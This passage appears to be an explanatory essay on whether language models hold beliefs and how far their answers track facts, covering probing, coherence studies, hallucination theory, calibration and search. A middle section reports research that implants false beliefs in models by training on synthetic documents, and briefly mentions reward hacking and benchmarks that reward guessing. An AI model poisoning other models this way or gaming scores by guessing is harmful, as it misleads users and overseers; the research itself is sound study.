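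His example of a nursing robot shows that attributing a belief can predict behavior well even when the belief is false. Somebody moves the pills while the robot is away. The robot returns at pill time and goes to the drawer where it left them, and we can predict this because we know that it believes* they are still there. A nurse who relied on the robot's belief* and went to the same drawer would find it empty.

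Schwitzgebel argues that his account fits our reasons for caring what people believe, since we want to know how they would act, what they would feel and what they would infer. The man in the bus shelter has another reason, which is that he wants to know about the bus. His reason is compatible with superficialism, since Susanna's belief could still consist of her tendencies, but it gives an inquirer grounds to care what underlies them. As with the mercury thermometer, the mechanism may determine whether a source that has been right so far will be right in the next case.

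### Belief as an internal state

Other philosophers think belief consists partly in whatever underlies the behaviour. Schwitzgebel names Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who argue that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying cognitive architecture.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we can learn about the world from things that have no beliefs. For example, we can learn about words from a dictionary and use tracks in the snow to work out which animals have passed. An internal representation isn't necessarily a belief either. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't is not a mistake, but believing it is. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a belief is a representation whose standard of correctness is truth.

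One argument holds that a language model with only pretraining has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to help it predict text. If a false but simpler picture of the world helped it predict text better than a true one, those states would be working as they should. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the same states, and they can then become beliefs.

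Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and as a by-product they track the truth about some things. A network trained only to predict text might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that and still refuse to call the result belief. A standard of correctness also specifies only what a state is supposed to do, and the state may fail to do it, as a stopped clock fails to tell the time.

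### Four standards for a belief inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a language model's beliefs. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one will win her a dollar if it happens. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want it. But researchers can inspect and change every number in the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the network marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in producing its output. They propose four standards that such a representation can meet to varying degrees.

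*Accuracy* requires the representation to mark sentences correctly on topics where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise, the beliefs wouldn't help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can test this only on settled questions, where truth correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true sentences from false ones. Their data included "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had found something other than truth.

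A representation is *coherent* if its marks are consistent with one another. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. Its marks should also be consistent across combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it can't be both, so a representation that marks both as true is incoherent. For the same reason, coherence can't show that the marks track truth, because a representation that marked what is true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

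*Uniformity* requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Researchers could then find the representation using questions with known answers and read it on questions without known answers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern of activity that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negative sentences. Uniformity isn't enough on its own either, since a network could mark widely held opinions in the same way on every subject.

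To meet the standard of *use*, the representation has to affect the model's output as a belief would. Researchers can test this by changing the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers switch its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. The model was probably using that representation. But models also use many representations that aren't beliefs, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. It is also hard to say in general how a model would use a belief, because true beliefs would help it deceive as well as inform.

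Of the four standards, only accuracy compares the representation with the world, and it does so only on questions that people have already settled. Herrmann and Levinstein say test sets can't include claims such as that string theory is the right account of quantum gravity, although we would very much like to know what models think about them. The question about the chemist's compound is also unsettled, so a representation could meet all four standards and still be wrong about it.

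### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) returned to studying behaviour, using newer models. They asked whether a model's answers to many questions about one case are consistent with a single degree of belief.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

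The model answered 16 questions about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The other 12 were four problems, each worded in three ways. For example, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not, or asked whether to screen when missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who wants the best average result should answer yes to all three if the probability is above 20% and no if it is below.

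Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z / (1 − z). Each decision question has its own α and β. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely. The chance of a "yes" is one half when logit(z) equals −α/β, and a larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. With invented values of 4.4 for α and 2 for β, the switch comes at a z of about 0.10. The model would say "yes" about 18% of the time at a z of 0.05, and about 84% of the time at 0.20. For the question that asks for a number, they assumed that the model's answers scatter around z itself.

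They estimated α, β and the other settings on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, which extends the AUC to answers other than yes or no, so guessing would again score 0.5. They also used R², which compares the errors with those from always predicting the average answer.

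Concordance and R² generally rose with capability across the nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Highly capable models had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and an R² between 60% and 90%, while weaker models scored much lower. In the weaker models, a higher z still made "yes" more likely, but the relationship was noisy. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing a more flexible curve, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

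A harder test was to predict answers of a kind that the equation had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the decisions with an instructed threshold, and added the threshold, τ:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this to two ways of presenting the problem and predicted the third, then did the same with three domains, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, the AUC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The weaker models did significantly worse than before.

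An observer usually doesn't need all 16 answers. For the best models, the one answer that stated a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of an estimate from all the other answers, measured as concordance above chance. For weak models, that answer was a much poorer summary of the others. The strongest model also came closest to switching at the threshold in its instructions. Weaker models switched at different points for equivalent problems, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

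It is less clear what exactly has the belief. In another experiment, two models each wrote five passages of reasoning about each case and gave a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the passages. So when the chemist says that "the model" believes her compound is toxic, she may be describing a belief that only some runs would reach.

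Smolin and Wilder had the true outcomes for their cases, but they give no figure for how well z predicts them. Their supplement instead uses the outcomes to test whether a model's decision contains information about the outcome that z leaves out. For highly capable models they found little, with average violations below 5% in relative terms. This supports the claim that z summarises whatever information the decisions contain, but it doesn't show that they contain much, because a model whose beliefs and decisions were unrelated to kidney disease would show no violations either.

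### How a coherent model can be wrong

An invented example shows how a model can believe something without being right. Three models estimate the probability of kidney disease for the same 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have it. Half the patients are over 60, and that half includes 170 of the 200 with the disease. Each model assigns a probability of 34% to half the patients and 6% to the rest, but the models choose the halves differently.

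| Patients to whom the model gives 34% | Share of sick patients | Share of healthy patients | Likelihood ratio | Actual rate of disease among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those over 60 | 85% | 41% | 2.1 | 34% |
| Those aged 60 or under | 15% | 59% | 0.26 | 6% |
| Those with an even record number | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 20% |

All three models act on their stated probabilities. If told to screen at 20% or above, each screens only its 34% group, and it accepts the four-to-one bet on only those patients. The stated probability predicts every one of these decisions, so all three models would get a perfect concordance score. They would also pass the test in Smolin and Wilder's supplement, because once we know the probability, the decision adds no information about the patient.

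It is therefore reasonable to say that each model believes its 34% group is at higher risk. Only the first model's belief is evidence that its group is. The second model's belief is evidence that its group is at lower risk, and a doctor who knew the model's record could use it by reversing its answers. The third model's belief is not evidence either way.

Coherence is still useful to somebody who wants to learn from a model. If a model answers both that a compound is toxic and that it isn't, one answer must be wrong, whereas a coherent model's answers could all be right. Coherence also makes a model's track record with one wording informative about its answers to another. If a model's answers all follow from one degree of belief, a doctor who has checked its stated probabilities has learned something about its screening decisions too. By contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy on toxicity questions depended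 so heavily on the prompt that its track record with one wording would have been a poor guide to its accuracy with another.

Coherence is a fair reason to expect more accuracy from a model before checking its answers, because Smolin and Wilder found more coherence in more capable models, and capable models get more questions right. But this reasoning relies on the kinds of question that tests of general capability contain. The chemist can't use it to tell whether a model that does well on those tests is right about liver toxicity in new compounds, where a false generalisation could make every answer consistent and wrong.

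### Which disagreements matter to the inference

The chemist's inference does not depend on whether belief requires consciousness. If one colleague says the model believes a claim and another says it only believes* it, both should multiply the same starting odds by the same likelihood ratio. Similarly, someone who finds McCarthy's three beliefs absurd can learn as much about the room from the thermostat as someone who accepts them.

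Hofweber and colleagues' condition matters only indirectly. Calling a state a belief because truth is its standard doesn't make the state more accurate, but the training that gave it that standard might have. The chemist would want to know whether that training covered anything like her compound.

What a state is about matters. Suppose a network has a state that marks claims scientists accept, and a researcher takes it for a marker of truth. For compounds with well-known effects, the two readings agree. But nobody has tested the chemist's compound, so scientists don't yet accept any claim about its effect on the liver. The state would leave "this compound is toxic to the liver" unmarked, and the researcher would report that the model believes the compound is safe.

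Views that build accuracy into belief, such as Dennett's and Herrmann and Levinstein's, support inferring what is true from what a model believes, but only on some subjects. If a model counts as a believer partly because it is right about cities and common facts, anyone who accepts that it has beliefs should also accept that it is usually right about those subjects. The chemist, like Democritus's visitor, still needs a record of the model's accuracy on toxicity.

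A system's internal structure matters even if superficialists are right that it isn't part of belief. One model might recall the test result for each compound, while another works it out from the compound's structure. A superficialist can credit both with the same beliefs about the tested compounds, but only the second model has a method that might still work on the chemist's new compound.

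## What connects a language model's answers to the facts

When a language model answers from memory, its answer is connected to the fact through several steps. If it recalls the result of a toxicity test, somebody ran the test, somebody wrote about it, and developers trained the model on that writing. A different result would have changed the answer only if it had made a difference at every step.

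### From the event to the answer

Suppose a drug already on the market injures the liver. Some patients develop jaundice, and their doctors suspect the drug. One doctor publishes a case report, reviewers collect similar reports, and reference works add a warning. Developers train a model on these texts, and it answers yes when somebody asks whether the drug harms the liver.

The connection can break at any step, so the model might have answered yes even if the drug had been harmless. Doctors may blame the drug for damage that alcohol caused, or miss an injury that takes months to appear. They may notice the injury and never write about it. Later authors often repeat earlier ones, so a hundred warnings may all come from one mistaken case report. In training, the model may learn what is usual for this class of drug and miss what the texts report about this one. It may also answer yes out of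 caution, whatever it learned.

These losses add up. Suppose that published texts describe 80% of harmful drugs and 10% of harmless ones as harmful, and that the model answers "harmful" for 90% of the drugs that the texts describe as harmful and 20% of the others. It then answers "harmful" for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, of the harmful drugs, and for 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27%, of the harmless ones. The texts have a likelihood ratio of 8 as evidence about the drug, and the answer has a ratio of 4.5 as evidence about the texts, but the answer has a ratio of only 2.8 as evidence about the drug.

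A model's answer from memory is like hearsay passed on many times. Hearsay is a witness's report of what somebody else said, offered as proof that it was true. Courts in many countries restrict it, partly because lawyers can't cross-examine the original speaker. A model's answer is also harder to trace than hearsay, because a witness can usually name the person who told her, whereas a model usually can't identify the texts that led to its answer.

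### Nozick's sensitivity condition

Robert Nozick gave a precise test for this kind of connection in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a person knows that p only if p is true, she believes it, and she wouldn't believe it if it were false. Philosophers call the last condition sensitivity. Nozick also required that she would still believe p if circumstances were slightly different but p were still true.

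In one of Nozick's examples, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was well, and she would have believed them. Nozick thinks she still knows that he is well, because looking at him would have shown her if he wasn't. Nozick therefore asks what she would have believed if her grandson had been ill and she had used the same method. If she had relied on the family's word, she would have failed this test even though they were telling the truth.

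We apply the test to a model's answer that a drug is harmful by imagining that the drug is harmless, while keeping the training method and the question the same. We then ask what doctors would have seen, what they would have written, and what the model would have learned. Models answer partly at random, so sensitivity is a matter of degree, measured by how much less often the model would have answered "harmful".

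An answer can fail this test and still be evidence. In Ernest Sosa's example, a man drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way, but he has excellent grounds for his belief because bags hardly ever snag. The chemist's model might call her compound toxic because similar compounds are toxic. If hers were a harmless exception, the model would still call it toxic. Its answer depends on facts about the other compounds, and is evidence about hers to the extent that exceptions are rare.

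### Facts that the training text leaves out

If a person's birthday is missing from a model's training text, the model cannot infer it from other people's birthdays. Models often answer questions about such facts anyway, and researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

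The proof connects writing a valid statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement when it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues showed that:

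err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

A model can fail the test by accepting errors, but it accepts an error only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts a large share of the errors must also write errors often. It can also fail by rejecting valid statements. If the valid statements it rejects make up much of the real text, a calibrated model must give a similar share of its probability to statements it rejects. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can have a total probability of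 at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that share must go to errors.

A missing birthday has 365 possible dates, 364 of them wrong. A model with no reason to prefer any date gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. err_test is therefore one half and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%. A model that always writes "I don't know" avoids these errors, but it is badly calibrated because real text seldom consists of that sentence.

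To estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many don't appear at all, so the errors may be about other people.

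The full theorem in the 2025 version is weaker than this rule of thumb. It holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples. If s is 20%, there are 364 possible wrong dates, and calibration is perfect, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% with a million examples but 18% with a hundred million.

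The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions put to a model or the answer "I don't know". Miao and Kearns tested the 2023 bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), partly by training models on invented biographies and varying how many appeared only once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that hallucination changed as the bound predicts.

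### Why further training doesn't remove the guesses

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined for the 2025 version of their paper mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. Developers who choose the highest-scoring model will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

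OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. o4-mini got slightly more questions right overall, but only 24% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 46% for the small GPT-5.

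A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let t be the confidence above which we want a model to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability c of being right then has an expected score of:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering, so it should answer. At 70% it would lose an average of 0.2 points, so it should decline. Thresholds of 50% and 90% need penalties of 1 and 9. The 2025 version gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but that would set the threshold at 67%. The *Nature* version has the correct figure. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would lose a net 51 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and the small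 GPT-5 would lose 4.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmark questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline when it is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

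They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

The theorem applies only to pretrained models and to facts that follow no pattern. Liver toxicity follows patterns, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the chemist's question. The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know".

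Models also make errors when they have the information they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes cases in which a prompt's evidence supports one answer, but the model follows an association that was more frequent in its training text. For *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers invented 50 pairs of people and further trained copies of the same model on sentences about them. The person the model preferred as the answer changed when the researchers varied only how often the sentences linked each name to a keyword. Frequency in text is a poor guide to truth because authors write more about some people and subjects than others.

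The argument about incentives has less direct support. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but ran no experiment to separate them. Comparing o4-mini with the small GPT-5 doesn't separate them either, because the models differ in many other ways.

Later work suggests that changing the incentive can help, depending on how the reward is designed. Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) indicate that developers can train models to follow a stated confidence threshold. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards for stating confidence can make a model less accurate, especially on harder questions. A well-designed reward makes a model's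 answers better evidence by removing guesses that had no connection to the facts, but it doesn't connect the model to any new facts.

### When the text is false

Researchers can find out what a model's beliefs depend on by training it on text that contradicts the facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, they started with a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had another model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained a copy of Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

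One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers tested how widely this belief affected the models' answers by asking for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told the models that their training had included something false and to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns.

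Most of the implanted beliefs survived. The models used them in related tasks and often defended them with details from the invented documents. For comparison, the researchers skipped the training and instead wrote persuasive instructions that presented the false fact as true. Given these instructions, Llama also used the fact in related tasks, but it often gave it up when challenged. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, more reasoning made almost no difference.

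The implanted beliefs also looked true in the model's internal representations. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. For most kinds of fact, it tended to classify the false version as true and the real fact as false. They then used a smaller Llama model to build stricter probes that looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths.

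| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
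| Obvious scientific or historical error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A probe that detects a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the statement. Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probes partly picked up features of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The obvious errors were the hardest to implant. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Training generally worked better when the original model had assigned the false version a higher probability. The apparent credibility of the documents mattered little. Results were about the same whether the documents named respected institutions, invented ones or none, although a careful human reader would have wanted to know who was making the claim.

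The text changed but the temperature at which bakers bake cakes didn't, so these beliefs were sensitive to the text and not to the world. The model resisted the inverse cube law because it had already learned from a great deal of text that agrees with the inverse square law, and 40,000 documents weren't enough to override that. Its resistance therefore doesn't show that it had some other contact with gravity. The real text is accurate because physicists measured gravity and wrote down what they found. That text protected the model from the false documents, but a model has no such protection on an obscure subject where a few authors are wrong.

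Few subjects have 40,000 documents that all make the same mistake, so it matters how much false text it takes to change a model's beliefs. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks and settings, but each gave users a different main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. Each copy came to endorse the motive in its own documents, and readings from a truth probe fitted before the training matched what the copies endorsed. Beliefs shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text. The copy trained only on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. All four copies learned about the same real population, so at least three were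 wrong about its main motive.

An implanted belief may still have limited effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports training Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but it didn't.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model, the small Qwen3-8B, to treat whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They measured how often it acted on a new false fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The beliefs were weaker under challenge than those produced by training on each fact separately.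 The trained model sometimes invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as out of date. When the original model acted on a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, so a reader could have checked it.

### Search, code and sensors

A system that searches the web can use information that wasn't in its training text. If a regulator adds a liver warning to a drug's page one morning, the system can find it that afternoon, but a model answering from memory won't have it until its developers retrain it. The searching system's answer depends on whether the fact is on a web page and whether the system finds that page and interprets it correctly.

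Web search can make a model's answers much more accurate. GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, and OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version with web search answered 90% correctly. SimpleQA is a favourable test for search, though, because its questions were chosen to have short, settled answers that web pages could support.

Each new step can fail. The system may search for the wrong drug because two names are similar, or find a page that is years out of date. Another model may have written the page from memory, which brings back all the problems of the longer route. Someone may have written a false page on purpose. In all of these cases, the answer depends closely on the page but may not depend on the facts about the drug.

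A search may also find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess then. A system can do better, as the models in Shi and colleagues' liver study did when told to abstain if the search results held no direct evidence.

Running code helps with a different kind of question, such as how many times a letter appears in a word. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. This is difficult partly because the model receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. A one-line program would give the correct answer, which is one. Nozick's condition is hard to apply here, because a word with two Ds would be a different word. But we can run the program on other words and check that its count changes correctly. The program can still count the wrong thing, for example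 if the model writes code that counts only lower-case letters.

A sensor can connect a model's answers to the facts even more directly. Suppose the chemist connects her model to a laboratory robot that exposes liver cells to her compound and measures how many die. The compound's effect on the cells then influences the answer, even if nobody has published anything about it. The result may still be wrong if the robot takes the wrong vial, if the detector is faulty, or if cells in a dish react differently from a liver.

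## Whether a system knows when it is likely to be right

Even a model whose answers are closely connected to the facts will get some of the chemist's compounds wrong, and she would like to know which ones. A model that flags the answers that are more likely to be wrong can be more useful to her than a more accurate model that doesn't.

Suppose a researcher wants to sort 1,000 compounds into toxic and harmless, and her laboratory has time to test 500. One model sorts 80% of them correctly but doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong, so she has to choose the 500 tests at random. About 100 of the untested compounds will be in the wrong group. A second model sorts only 71% correctly but marks half its answers "unsure". It is right on 50% of those and 92% of the rest. If she tests the marked compounds, only 40 of the others will be in the wrong group. Without a laboratory, she would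 do better with the first model, which makes 200 errors to the second model's 290.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. It discriminates if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right, and we attach confidence to the same ten answers in three different ways:

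| Confidence | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 95% on all | 85% on all | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The flat confidences have a score of (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10, or 0.24. The AUC here compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, counting ties as half.

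The flat confidences are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The inflated ones separate right from wrong perfectly, although they average 91% when only 60% of the answers are right. Someone who had checked enough answers could correct the inflated confidences by reading 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", but this wouldn't work for the flat ones, because they are all the same. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so we can't tell from a poor score which is missing.

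### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, or token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, we can read off the probability of that letter. For longer answers, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give the cube root of 0.243, or about 0.62. This measures how probable the wording is, which can differ from how probable the claim is. "Toxic" and "It is toxic" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which arises when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written "therefore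 the answer should be C", that text strongly biases the probability of C as its final answer.

We can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. One sign of this imitation is that, in tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences stated by models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, as people's often are. Even so, in the three models for which they compared the two, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

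A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven answers out of ten are "toxic", the confidence is 70%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how widely they are spread over the groups. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) found that semantic entropy over ten answers did better than a confidence figure the model stated after an equally long stretch of reasoning. But agreement measures only how stable an answer is, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will still get a high confidence score.

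Finally, researchers can train an estimator, such as a probe, to predict whether the model will get a question right. The estimator learns directly from the model's successes and failures on questions with known answers, but it needs many checked answers and may not work on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

### The early results

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities of three early models were not calibrated on question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, reported much better results with larger models. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that it could see the lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both its accuracy and its calibration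 worse.

For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence. This method worked better when they first showed the model several of its own attempts at the question. Answers with confidence above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

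Most of these models had only been through pretraining. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained further on human ratings, calibration looked very poor. Such training tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward. The researchers largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions with a simple correction, dividing the logarithms of the odds by 2.5 (a setting known as the temperature). With two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to about 76% but never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so the training had not removed the information that separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that this correction couldn't undo.

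### Recent measurements

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated how likely each guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probabilities came from US Social Security Administration life tables. The models were 34.2% confident of being within 1 year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

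Psychologists have long found the same hard-easy effect in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The chemist can't correct her model's confidence by subtracting nine points from every answer, because the right correction depends on how hard her question is for the model. Reasoning models did much better on the life-expectancy questions, where their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

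For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact calculation, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

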